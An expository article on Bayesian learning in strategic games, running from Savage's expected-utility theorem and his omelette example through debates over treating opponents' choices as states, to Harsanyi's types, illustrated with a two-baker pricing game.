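# Bayesian learning in strategic games: from Savage's decision theory to players who learn about each other

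## What did Savage show about one person facing nature?

Bayesian learning in games is the study of players who assign probabilities to what their opponents will do, revise those probabilities as they play, and choose accordingly. It is part of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, from an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763.

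Bayesian learning in games rests on a decision theory about one person with no opponent. The American statistician Leonard J. Savage gave that theory its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had a probability for every uncertain event and a numerical value for every outcome, and always took the option with the highest average value.

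### The omelette

In Savage's example, a man is finishing an omelette for which his wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl and must either go into the omelette or go to waste. He can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unbroken.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
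| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, each a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the choice. The cells are consequences, which are anything that may happen to the person. The rows are acts. Formally, an act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act.

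Savage's scheme can also represent further uncertainties and later decisions. If the man does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, he splits the two states into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and this culinary fact. If a ruined omelette would leave him choosing between toast and a restaurant, "break into bowl" becomes two acts, one for each fallback. A series of decisions over time becomes a single choice among complete plans. Game theorists likewise treat a player's strategy as a complete plan.

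### Seven postulates

Savage started from preferences between acts, meaning which of two acts a person would take if he had to take one. He then laid down seven postulates, P1 to P7, that restrict those preferences. He regarded them as a crude theory of how people behave, but thought their main use was to check his own decisions, much as a person uses logic to find contradictions among his beliefs.

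P1 is ordering. The person can compare any two acts, and if he likes f at least as well as g, and g at least as well as h, then he likes f at least as well as h. Savage wrote that when he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs, and on a second look he always found that he did not really hold one of the three preferences.

P2 comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A businessman thinking of buying a property wonders whether the next presidential election matters. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. The formal postulate avoids the word "know". Under it, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event B does not occur, the preference between them cannot depend on what those consequences are. Mayo-Wilson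 (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, derives the businessman's conclusion from P1 and P2 in a few lines. In his example, a person prefers reading to jogging when it is cloudy and also when it is not, and therefore prefers reading to jogging.

According to P3, learning that an event has occurred never changes which of two consequences the person prefers. Savage considered an apparent counterexample, in which someone prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket before a picnic, then prefers the racket on hearing that there will be no water nearby. He replied that owning a bathing suit is an act, not a consequence. The consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and the news does not change how the person ranks them.

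Savage's postulate P4 introduces comparative probability. A person has a brown egg and a white egg, and an experimenter offers to pay him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. The experimenter will also replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so his choice affects only whether he wins the dollar. If he names the brown egg, Savage takes him to consider it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. P4 requires that he would name the same egg if the prize were a penny. Savage can therefore infer which event the person considers more probable from his choice, without asking how confident he feels.

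P5 says only that the person strictly prefers some consequence to some other. P6 says that if he strictly prefers one act to another, he can divide the world into finitely many events, each so improbable that he would keep this preference even if the consequence of either act on any one of them were changed to anything else. Savage had in mind a long run of coin tosses, in which any particular sequence of heads and tails is too unlikely to matter. He accepted that the new consequence could be death, observing that nobody who crosses a street to greet a friend treats dying as infinitely bad. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. It says that if the person likes an act f no better than any single consequence an act g might bring, he does not prefer f to g, and that the same holds with the preferences reversed.

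### The theorem

From these postulates Savage derived a representation theorem, a proof that one formula reproduces all the person's preferences. There is a probability P for events and a utility U, a number for each consequence, such that

**f is weakly preferred to g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g.**

"Weakly preferred" means liked at least as well. With finitely many states, the expected utility of f is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × U(f(s)).

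Savage first constructs the probability P. From postulates P1 to P5 he derives a relation, "no more probable than", that orders events as a probability would. P6 lets the person divide the world into any number of nearly equally probable pieces, and counting the pieces an event covers in ever finer divisions determines its probability. Savage then derives the utility U from gambles. If a person is indifferent between a five-egg omelette and an 80 per cent chance of a six-egg omelette with no omelette otherwise, the five-egg omelette has utility 0.8 on a scale where the six-egg omelette has 1 and no omelette has 0. P is unique, and U is unique once the person has chosen a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

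The omelette shows how the formula works. Suppose the six-egg omelette has utility 1, or 0.9 with a saucer to wash. The five-egg omelette has 0.8, or 0.7 with either a saucer to wash or a good egg wasted, and no omelette has 0. Let p be the man's probability that the egg is good. Breaking it into the bowl then has expected utility p, breaking it into the saucer has 0.7 + 0.2p, and throwing it away has 0.8 − 0.1p. He should use the bowl if p is above 7/8, throw the egg away if p is below 1/3, and use the saucer in between.

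He cannot work out p from the theorem alone. On Savage's view, two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different probabilities, and each need only be consistent with himself. If a person finds an inconsistency among his opinions, the theory gives him no rule for choosing which one to change. Savage also conceded that the postulates imply more precision than anyone has, since he could only roughly state his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat.

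### Learning about a coin

The sure-thing principle (P2) also gives a rule for learning. To determine whether a person prefers f to g *given* an event D, Savage changed the two acts so that they have the same consequences outside D, and then compared them. The principle guarantees that the choice of shared consequences doesn't affect the result.

Now let the two acts be bets, with the same prize, on events B and C. Outside D the modified bets pay alike, so the comparison comes down to "B and D" against "C and D". Probability given D must therefore be ordinary probability confined to D and rescaled so that D itself has probability one:

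P(B | D) = P(B and D) / P(D)

Since P(B and D) equals P(D | B) × P(B), Bayes' rule follows:

P(B | D) = P(D | B) × P(B) / P(D)

P(B) is the prior, the person's probability before the evidence, and P(B | D) is the posterior, his probability after it. The derivation concerns preferences the person holds now about bets that count only if D occurs. Savage read the result as the probability the person will hold once he has seen D, because in his scheme, choosing after an observation is the same as choosing in advance a plan for each thing one might observe. Applying this to a real person requires the extra assumption that he will keep to his plan. The formula also implies that if the prior probability of B is zero, the posterior is zero whatever the evidence, which matters a great deal in games.

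For Savage a probability is a person's opinion, so he needed to explain what it means for a coin to have an unknown bias p, the chance of heads on each toss. He relied on a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If a person thinks the order of heads and tails in a sequence is irrelevant, his opinions are exactly those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed bias and holds a prior over what it is.

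Let that prior be uniform, with all values of p between 0 and 1 on an equal footing, and let the coin fall heads 7 times in 10 tosses. By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average value of p under that posterior:

∫p⁸(1 − p)³ dp ÷ ∫p⁷(1 − p)³ dp = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

The observed frequency was 0.70, and the uniform prior moves the forecast slightly towards one half. After h heads in n tosses, the forecast is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so the prior's effect shrinks as n grows. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast is 701/1,002, or just under 0.70.

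Savage proved that this kind of convergence is general. Suppose the person is comparing a bias of 0.7 with a bias of 0.5. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Seventy heads in 100 tosses raise the odds by a factor of about 3,700. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and its terms are positive on average whenever the true hypothesis and its rival predict different frequencies. By the law of large numbers, the odds in favour of the true hypothesis then grow without limit. A person who expects to make many such observations can be almost certain, before making any, that they will lead him to the truth.

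How fast a person learns depends on the prior. In one of Savage's examples, Peter will see a random sample of 1,001 ballots from a large electorate. He is nearly sure that 55 per cent voted for a measure and 45 per cent against, and he gives the reverse split a probability of one in ten billion. If the reverse split is the true one, the sample has only about an even chance of raising his probability for it to at least 0.05.

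In both the coin and ballot examples, the quantity being estimated is fixed, so the first toss and the thousandth are evidence about the same p. If someone swapped the coin at toss 500, the earlier tosses would keep pulling the forecast towards the old coin's bias.

### Nature and small worlds

Problems of this kind are games against nature. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work was Savage's starting point. In 1945 Wald treated a statistical problem as a two-person game with nature as the opponent. He proposed the minimax rule, which keeps the largest expected loss as small as possible, as if nature wanted to harm the experimenter. Wald granted that nature can hardly want this. Savage considered the idea of a malevolent nature one of the serious misunderstandings that come from confusing this theory with game theory.

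Nature differs from a strategic opponent in three ways. Whether the egg is good or rotten does not depend on which dish the man picks up. Nature does not respond to what he did yesterday or to what he is likely to do today. It also has no aims, so he cannot learn about it by asking what it would like to happen. These assumptions are built into the form of the model rather than stated as a separate postulate, because the model uses one probability over states to evaluate every act. If breaking an egg into a saucer could turn it rotten, a single p could not be used for all three rows of the table.

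Savage himself stated a second restriction, that his theory applies only to small worlds, decision problems whose relevant possibilities a person can list and weigh in advance. Taken literally, the theory has a person choose one policy for his entire life, in full detail, against every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", and added that nobody can plan a picnic or play chess that way. He admitted that he had no criteria for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

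A small world is a coarse version of a larger one. For someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. In the world of all twelve eggs, that statement covers 2,048 states. Consequences are coarse too. Savage's character Jones, deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a convertible, treats owning it as a certain outcome, but how much he enjoys it will depend on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm. Savage found that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still produce probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world around it. He thought this danger was remote but had no practical test for it. Critics have since argued that a game against a thinking opponent is not a small world.

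By Giocoli's account, Savage wanted to rebuild statistics as a theory of rational action, which was Wald's project, with personal probability added. *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1958), a lecture from a few years later, describes the broader movement as a shift from asking what to believe under uncertainty to asking what to do. The second half of Savage's book was supposed to justify the standard statistical methods of the day on this new basis. It did not succeed, and he wrote in the preface to the later edition that "Freud alone could explain" why he had left the promise in. Economists took up the first half. Savage had not written it for game theorists, but Giocoli describes how, by the late 1970s and early 1980s, John Harsanyi and others had made it the logical basis of Bayesian game theory.

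### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game that shows the difference. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal the pennies together. The matcher wins if the pennies agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each cell gives the matcher's payoff and then the mismatcher's.

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
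| Matcher plays tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose the matcher believes the other player will show heads with probability q. His expected payoff is then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what he believes the others will do, so heads is the matcher's best response if q is above one half. So far this is Savage's theory, with the other player's penny as the uncertain state instead of the egg.

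A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite actions, because the loser would always do better by turning his coin over. It does have one in mixed strategies, which pick actions at random with set probabilities. In this equilibrium each player chooses heads with probability one half, and neither can raise or lower his average payoff of zero by changing his strategy alone. Savage pointed out that the value of any randomised act is an average of the values of the acts it mixes, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A player in this equilibrium has no positive reason to randomise, but doing so does not lower his average payoff.

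One round of matching pennies is a stage game. In a repeated game, players play the same stage game round after round, and here each player sees what happened in earlier rounds. Players usually discount later payoffs, multiplying a payoff t rounds away by δᵗ, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, winning 1 next round is worth 0.9 now, and winning 1 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 10.

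A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that gives the player's action, or his probabilities over actions, after every possible history of play. Savage described the same idea for poker, as a notebook in which a player writes down beforehand what he would do in every possible situation. The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. In two rounds of matching pennies, a player has 32 strategies even without randomising, because he needs a first move and a second move for each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. In three rounds he has 2²¹, a little over two million.

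Suppose the matcher faces an opponent who has shown heads 7 times in 10. With the uniform prior, he puts the chance of another head at 8/12, plays heads, and expects to gain 1/3 a round. This is the right choice if the opponent is a coin, and his forecast will keep improving as he plays. But if the opponent is a person who can see him playing heads, her best response is to switch to tails, so the frequency he is estimating no longer stays fixed.

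## Can another player's choice count as a state of nature?

In a single round of matching pennies, the mismatcher commits her penny before she sees the matcher's, so she cannot react to it. It therefore seems reasonable to apply Savage's theory directly to a one-round game, with her penny as the state the matcher is uncertain about. The same approach fits any game. A player's states are the other players' possible strategies, his acts are his own strategies, and he maximises expected utility.

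Early game theorists did not treat another player's choice as a state of nature. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the subject in 1944, chose to interpret probability as long-run frequency, and a choice that one person makes once has no long-run frequency. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, recall that theorists of that period used expected utility for games against nature and equilibrium for games between people, and saw no need to reconcile the two. They credit a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa with one of the earliest suggestions that a player might form a prior over an adversary's strategies, based on the structure of the game and what he knows of the adversary's psychology, and then choose the best act against that prior.

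### Is a prior all that a player needs?

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argue that a player can treat the other players' choices as states of nature and so faces a one-person decision problem like any other. In their view, he should form probabilities over what the others will do, by whatever means he likes, and maximise expected utility. He doesn't need an equilibrium concept or a theory of what the others believe about his beliefs. If he wants better probabilities, he should consult cognitive psychology, since how other people choose is a question of fact. Savage's theory doesn't specify how likely the sixth egg in his omelette example is to be rotten, and on this view it doesn't specify how likely an opponent is to make a particular choice either.

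If another player's choice counts as a state of nature, it makes little difference whether a game has two players or ten, or whether one player's gain is another's loss, because in every case each player weighs his options against his own probabilities for what the others will do. Whether the players meet once or many times matters more than in the usual theory, since repeated meetings give each of them evidence about the others.

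Rational players also need not end up in equilibrium. Suppose the matcher thinks it 70 per cent likely that the mismatcher will show heads, so he shows heads. She thinks he will probably show tails, so she shows heads too, and loses. Both maximised expected utility, but her forecast was wrong. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had taken a similar approach to finite games in which players move in turn and know every earlier move. He proposed that each player assign probabilities to all the later choices and reason backwards from the end, instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium.

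The economist John Harsanyi (1982) objected, in a comment on the paper, that game theory's solution concepts describe rational action among players who all expect each other to be rational, so dropping them throws away important information about the opponents. He added that even when players doubt each other's rationality, the theory can help them form sensible expectations. The comment drew on a stronger claim from his work in the 1960s, that the payoffs of a game determine the probabilities that rational players assign to each other's choices. If that claim is right, a hunch does not justify the matcher in settling on 70 per cent, because one half is the only probability for heads that fits a mismatcher who is rational and expects him to be rational.

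Kadane and Larkey developed their answer in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), which separates theories of how people should choose from theories of how they do choose. Expected utility is a theory of the first kind, but forecasting an opponent is a matter for the second. A theory of how perfectly rational people should play accurately predicts only people who play that way. On this view, a player who has evidence that his opponent is rational can include that evidence in his prior, along with everything else he knows. Roth and Schoumaker's *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games: Some Further Comments* (1983) brought experimental results into the argument, treating it as partly a question about behaviour.

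The dispute depends on how much a player can infer from knowing that the opponent is rational. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn examined this question in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982), published in the same year as the original exchange. He agreed with Kadane and Larkey that other people and their behaviour are as much part of the outside world as anything else, so their possible actions belong among a player's states. He then asked what follows if two players are rational, know each other's payoffs, know that they know them, and so on. Often nothing follows. The table below shows a game of the kind he used, with what Lucy pays Charlie in each cell.

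| | Lucy plays 1 | Lucy plays 2 | Lucy plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie plays 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Charlie plays 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Charlie plays 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both to play 1. But Charlie's best response is 2 if he expects Lucy to play 3, and 3 if he expects her to play 2. Lucy's best response is 2 if she expects Charlie to play 2, and 3 if she expects him to play 3. Every option is therefore a best response to some belief, so neither player can rule out any of the other's options by assuming that the other is rational, even if their rationality is common knowledge.

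Harsanyi needs a further principle that leads rational people from the payoffs to one particular belief. Spohn found no such principle in Harsanyi's papers, and pointed out that a belief is rational only in relation to evidence. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later proposed a procedure that starts from prior beliefs about each player and adjusts them step by step until they reach an equilibrium. Spohn asked why a player should revise a well-informed prior when he has learned nothing new. Spohn proved that equilibrium follows if the players also know each other's probabilities, but he could find no grounds for such knowledge in a single game. He thought the grounds would have to come from experience, for instance of earlier games.

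Kadane and Larkey are right on the narrow point that rationality alone does not fix a prior. Harsanyi's objection still has some force in games with a dominated option, one that does worse than some other option whatever the other player does. A player who knows his opponent is rational, yet puts a high probability on the opponent choosing such an option, has ignored something he knew.

### An act that the game does not contain

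Kadane and Larkey assumed that a player has probabilities over his opponents' choices. Savage's derivation of such probabilities requires a player to have preferences between all acts, meaning all functions from states to consequences.

Matching pennies has two states and two consequences, so there are four functions from states to consequences. Showing heads wins if the other player shows heads, and showing tails wins if she shows tails. The other two functions are "win whatever she does" and "lose whatever she does", and neither is available under the rules. In a game against nature this would not matter, because we can imagine acts that nobody can carry out. In Savage's omelette example, the sixth egg is equally likely to be rotten whether or not the man has an act that guarantees a good omelette.

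A state of nature does not depend on what a person does or could have done, but an opponent's choice can depend on the options he has. If the matcher had an option that won whatever the mismatcher did, she would lose with either side of the coin and have no reason to prefer one. Any probability he then put on her playing heads would apply to this new game. In a single round the mismatcher cannot know which option the matcher picks, but she knows what his options are and chooses with them in mind.

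Aumann and Dreze regard this as a basic difficulty that earlier writers had missed. Subjective probability is usually defined by a bet. The matcher's probability for heads is the number p at which he is indifferent between getting a dollar with an objective chance of p and getting a dollar if she shows heads. Offering him this bet changes the game, even when the change looks harmless. They illustrate this with a coordination game that they credit to the mathematician Sergiu Hart. The row player's payoff comes first.

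| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players would expect bottom and right, where each earns 7. Now suppose the row player has a side bet that pays him 8 if the column player chooses left, and the column player has one that pays her 8 if the row player chooses top.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The bets do not change anyone's best response. In both tables the row player should choose top only if he thinks left has a probability above 7/8. But with the bets, top and left becomes the best result for both players, and Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection now picks it instead of bottom and right. The bets have therefore changed the expectation they were meant to measure. Aumann and Dreze concede that side bets would work among players who all considered the two games essentially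 the same and knew this about each other.

They think the row player could not hold the bet in secret. If the column player suspects that he might have it, the game has already changed, and if she knows that he does not have it, then he does not. This argument seems to overlook that people are often certain of things that are false. If the column player is wrongly certain that no bet exists, she will play exactly as she would have without it.

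A cleverer device, which Hammond credits to the game theorist Pierpaolo Battigalli in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, adds an exact copy of the player to the game. The copy stands outside the game and bets on what the others will do. Its bets cannot affect anybody else's outcome, so the others have no reason to change their play, and an experimenter can offer the copy any act that Savage's derivation needs. Since the copy thinks like the player, its probabilities are also the player's. Hammond uses the device to derive expected utility maximisation in games, but he also has to assume that a player gives positive probability to every strategy that could still be rational for the others, which Savage's theory does not require. The device restores the full set of acts, but only by attributing to a player the choices of someone who is not playing.

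Aumann and Dreze's own solution does without the missing acts. The player ranks only lotteries whose prizes are either outcomes of the game, awarded outright, or the chance to play the game with one of his actual strategies. They assume the standard axioms for choice between lotteries, plus monotonicity: if one lottery gives a better result than another whatever the opponent does, the player prefers it. They prove that he ranks the lotteries by expected utility, using some probability distribution over the opponent's strategies.

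Matching pennies shows how the proof works. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and suppose the matcher is indifferent between showing heads and holding a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.6. If he chooses by tossing a fair coin, he wins half the time whatever the mismatcher does, so by monotonicity the mixture is worth 0.5. Heads is worth 0.6, so tails must be worth 0.4 for the two to average 0.5. He therefore chooses as if she will show heads with probability 0.6. If two of her strategies had identical effects, the theorem would determine only their combined probability, which is all he needs to make his choice.

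Aumann and Dreze cannot use Savage's method of testing a player's ranking of strategies by having him choose between two of them, because restricting him to two strategies puts him in a different game. They accept this and treat preference as a theoretical quantity, like mass or force in physics, which scientists connect to observation only after they have a theory.

### Does her choice depend on his?

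Savage's formula assumes that the state does not depend on the act. In the prisoner's dilemma, dropping that assumption can change which act has the higher expected payoff. Each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let q be a player's probability that the other cooperates, whatever he does himself. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has one of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is larger for every q. Now suppose the player thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.9 if he himself cooperates and 0.1 if he defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.7, and defecting only 1.4.

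Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, argues that theorists have been too quick to assume that players choose independently. He says the standard Bayesian model of games tacitly assumes that each player can change his own strategy without affecting the others' strategies. He concludes that if the players' priors are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero, the players cannot be choosing independently, and this dependence can lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. On his account, a player who wants to be individually rational, and so to defect, must not have a prior equivalent to the other player's.

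Frahm gives an example of a decision that does not split into independent parts. An all-knowing being tosses a coin. On heads it appears as an angel and pays a person a million dollars to choose an honest life, but only if he would also have chosen honesty on tails. On tails it appears as a demon and pays him to choose a dishonest life, but only if he would also have chosen dishonesty on heads. Planning to please whichever one appears earns nothing, while a person who would be honest in both cases has an even chance of the million. He cannot work out his best choice on heads without deciding what he would do on tails.

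The story depends on a being that knows what the person would have done. Ordinary players don't know this about each other. Spohn makes the same point about games played once, where nobody can find out the other's choice before making his own, short of telepathy. Two players who reason alike may well choose alike, and a player might treat his own inclination as a clue to the other's. But if he changes his mind at the last moment, that doesn't change the choice the other has already made. The numbers 0.9 and 0.1 describe what an observer could infer from seeing his move. Using them to choose also requires the view that a person should pick the act that would be the best news.

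The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to such numbers on different grounds. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that someone deciding what to do cannot also hold probabilities for his own options. The betting definition suggests why. A matcher offered a dollar if his own penny shows heads can turn it to heads and collect, so his willingness to bet reflects his control over the penny and not what he would have done without the bet. By the ratio formula, the probability of her choice given his act requires a probability for his act. Without one, he cannot derive 0.9 and 0.1 from a prior and would have to defend them as judgements about how his act influences hers. That is hard to do in a single simultaneous game, which is a good reason to keep independence there.

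### Preferences that run in a circle

The economist Marco Mariotti thought the problem went deeper than missing acts. In *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?* (1995), he argues that two of the least controversial axioms of decision theory, ordering and dominance, clash with elementary principles of game theory. He traces the clash to Savage's framework of states and acts itself. The following game illustrates the conflict but is not his proof. The row player chooses a, b or c, the column player chooses X, Y or Z, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

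| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| b | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |
| c | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |

Savage's test of whether the row player prefers a to b is to see which he chooses when those are his only two strategies. The column player then gets a higher payoff from X than from Z whichever he picks (2 rather than 1, or 1 rather than 0), so he can be sure that she will not play Z. Against both X and Y, a gives him a higher payoff than b, so he chooses a.

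The same reasoning applies when he can choose only between b and c. Y gives her a higher payoff than X in either row, so she will not play X, and b gives him a higher payoff than c against both Y and Z. When he can choose only between c and a, she will not play Y, and c gives him a higher payoff than a against both X and Z. He has chosen a over b, b over c and c over a. Savage's P1 forbids this cycle, yet each step assumed only that people avoid options that do worse in every case and expect others to avoid them too.

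A Bayesian can avoid the cycle by denying that the three small games measure one set of preferences. When c is removed, the row player is sure that the column player will not choose Z, and when a is removed, he is sure that she will not choose X. He maximises expected utility in each game, using probabilities that suit that game. In the full game he has one prior over X, Y and Z, which gives each of his strategies a single expected utility, so his preferences among them cannot be cyclic. The Bayesian therefore rejects the premise that a player's preference between two strategies in one game is whatever he would choose in another game that offers only those two.

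Aumann and Dreze reject that premise, and with it Savage's test of preference by choice. They credit Mariotti with some of their ideas, including the principle that players should rank only the strategies available in the game at hand. Mariotti concluded that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision theory". In a later paper, *Decisions in games* (1997), he doubted that Savage's axioms could justify Bayesian methods in games and suggested that other foundations were at least as convincing. The circle blocks the argument that a player must maximise expected utility because Savage proved it, though it does not show that a player who does so is inconsistent. A Bayesian who wants a proof for games needs different axioms, such as Aumann and Dreze's.

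### Savage games

Another way to keep Savage's framework is to leave opponents' choices out of the states. Grant, Meneghel and Tourky do this in *Savage games* (2016) and explain the idea with a second omelette. Leonard has broken five good eggs into a bowl when the doorbell rings. His flatmate Jimmie offers to finish cooking, and must break the sixth egg into either the bowl or a saucer. Leonard goes to the door, where he will find either the landlord or Jane, a neighbour he is fond of. If it is Jane, he must decide whether to invite her in to eat. He does not know whether Jimmie is happy about the romance or envious of it.

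The egg, the caller and Jimmie's feelings are uncertain, and each has two possibilities, which makes eight states. A strategy is a plan that assigns an action to each state, but a player can vary his action only with what he knows. Jimmie knows only his own feelings, so he has four plans: always use the bowl, always use the saucer, use the bowl when happy and the saucer when envious, or do the reverse. Leonard never invites the landlord, so his two plans differ only in what he does if the caller is Jane. Once both men have a plan, every state leads to a definite consequence, as in Savage's table.

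Each man's preferences rank pairs of plans, one for each man. A pair is an equilibrium if neither man prefers a pair he could reach by changing only his own plan. Leonard never has to compare pairs in which Jimmie's plans differ, because he can't change Jimmie's plan. The model contains no probabilities or payoffs. Grant and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when the preferences satisfy versions of the sure-thing principle and of Savage's P6, which concerns very improbable events. Harsanyi's Bayesian games, in which players have priors and private information, are a special case of the framework, which also covers players who dislike bets with unknown odds and therefore do not behave as if they had a single prior.

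This removes Mariotti's circle, because no opponent's choice appears as a state that must stay fixed while a player's options change. Grant and colleagues do not claim to solve the problem of observing preferences in games. They also set aside the question that Kadane and Larkey thought central. Jimmie compares his plans with Leonard's plan held fixed, and the model does not explain how Jimmie comes to know or guess that plan. It uses equilibrium in place of a prior over opponents.

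### Is a game a small world?

Even if the axioms can be repaired, Savage meant them only for small worlds. The economist Ken Binmore, who has stressed this restriction, recalls two proverbs Savage used to explain it in *Making decisions in large worlds*: "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world a person can always look before he leaps, while in a large one he has to leave some problems until they arise.

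In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) explains why the restriction matters for priors. On his reading of Savage, a person first asks what her gut feeling would be after each possible course of events, then adjusts the conflicting answers until they are consistent. Only then can she write down one prior from which Bayes' rule yields all of them. If something happens that she did not think through in advance, Bayes' rule gives her no reason to keep her old opinions. Binmore would let her add states to her list and describe her beliefs about the new events with a lower and an upper probability instead of one number.

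This could apply to an opponent who thinks. The matcher may have a careful prior over the mismatcher's habits and then notice that she has been watching his hand in a mirror. Her choice also depends on how she thinks he reasons, which depends on how he thinks she reasons, and he can hardly examine every step of that in advance. Binmore notes that game theorists cannot always assume that a player performs every calculation instantly and effortlessly, because some mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning that no proof can settle them either way.

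Yet Binmore does not object to Bayesian decision theory in games, since a game "counts as a small world in Savage's sense almost by definition". Its rules list the players, their strategies and the outcomes. Spohn had similarly treated the opponents' possible actions as a small world and left everything else about them to the player's probabilities. A defender can add that Savage never asked anyone to calculate the state. The man making the omelette does not need to know the chemistry of eggs, and the matcher can assign a single probability to heads while unsure about every step of the mismatcher's reasoning.

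This defence is strongest for one round of matching pennies, which has only two states and no later evidence that could surprise a player. It weakens as the game gets longer and the mismatcher's strategies run into the millions, because a prior over them must specify in advance what the matcher would believe after every possible history. The rules still determine every strategy, so the world remains small by Binmore's definition, but no real player could consider each strategy before choosing.

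## What does Bayesian rationality predict when a game is played once?

Even if the matcher accepts that he may assign a probability to the mismatcher showing heads, he still has to work out what that probability is. Her choice depends on what she expects him to do, so his forecast depends on what he thinks she expects. Her expectation depends in turn on what she thinks he expects, and this chain has no natural end.

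The regress gets worse when players do not know each other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described two competing firms whose owners do not know each other's costs. An owner setting a price needs an estimate of his rival's costs, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. He also needs to estimate what the rival thinks the owner's costs are, what the rival thinks the owner thinks the rival's costs are, and so on. In a ten-person game, each player has 9 first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones.

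### Types

Harsanyi replaced the sequence with one lottery. Before the game starts, nature draws a type for each player, which summarizes everything private to him, including his payoffs and beliefs. Each player learns his own type but not the others'. Everyone knows the probabilities of the draw, so each player can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the others' types are given his own. The players are like people at a card table who know the deck but see only their own hands, and game theory already had methods for analyzing such games.

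Take two bakers, Ada and Ben, who each have either low or high costs. Nature draws their types with these probabilities:

| | Ben has low costs | Ben has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ada has low costs | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ada has high costs | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If Ada has high costs, her probability that Ben has low costs is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. If she has low costs, it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ben's probability that Ada has low costs is 2/3 if his own are low and 1/4 if they are high. High-cost Ada therefore thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Ben assigns probability 2/3 to her having low costs, and a 0.6 chance that he assigns 1/4. This is her second-order belief. She can work out every higher level in the same way, so the four joint prior probabilities determine the entire hierarchy of beliefs.

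Each baker can now either cut prices or hold them. A low-cost baker earns more by cutting, whatever the other does. A high-cost baker earns 4 if both hold, 3 if she alone cuts, 1 if both cut, and 0 if she holds while the other cuts. If x is her probability that the other will cut, she expects to earn 4(1 − x) by holding and 3(1 − x) + x by cutting, so she should hold when x is below 0.5. Suppose both bakers plan to cut if their costs are low and hold if they are high. Then x is 0.4 for high-cost Ada and 0.25 for high-cost Ben, so both are right to hold. Every type of each baker does as well as it can against the other baker's plan, and Harsanyi called such a pair of plans a Bayesian equilibrium point.

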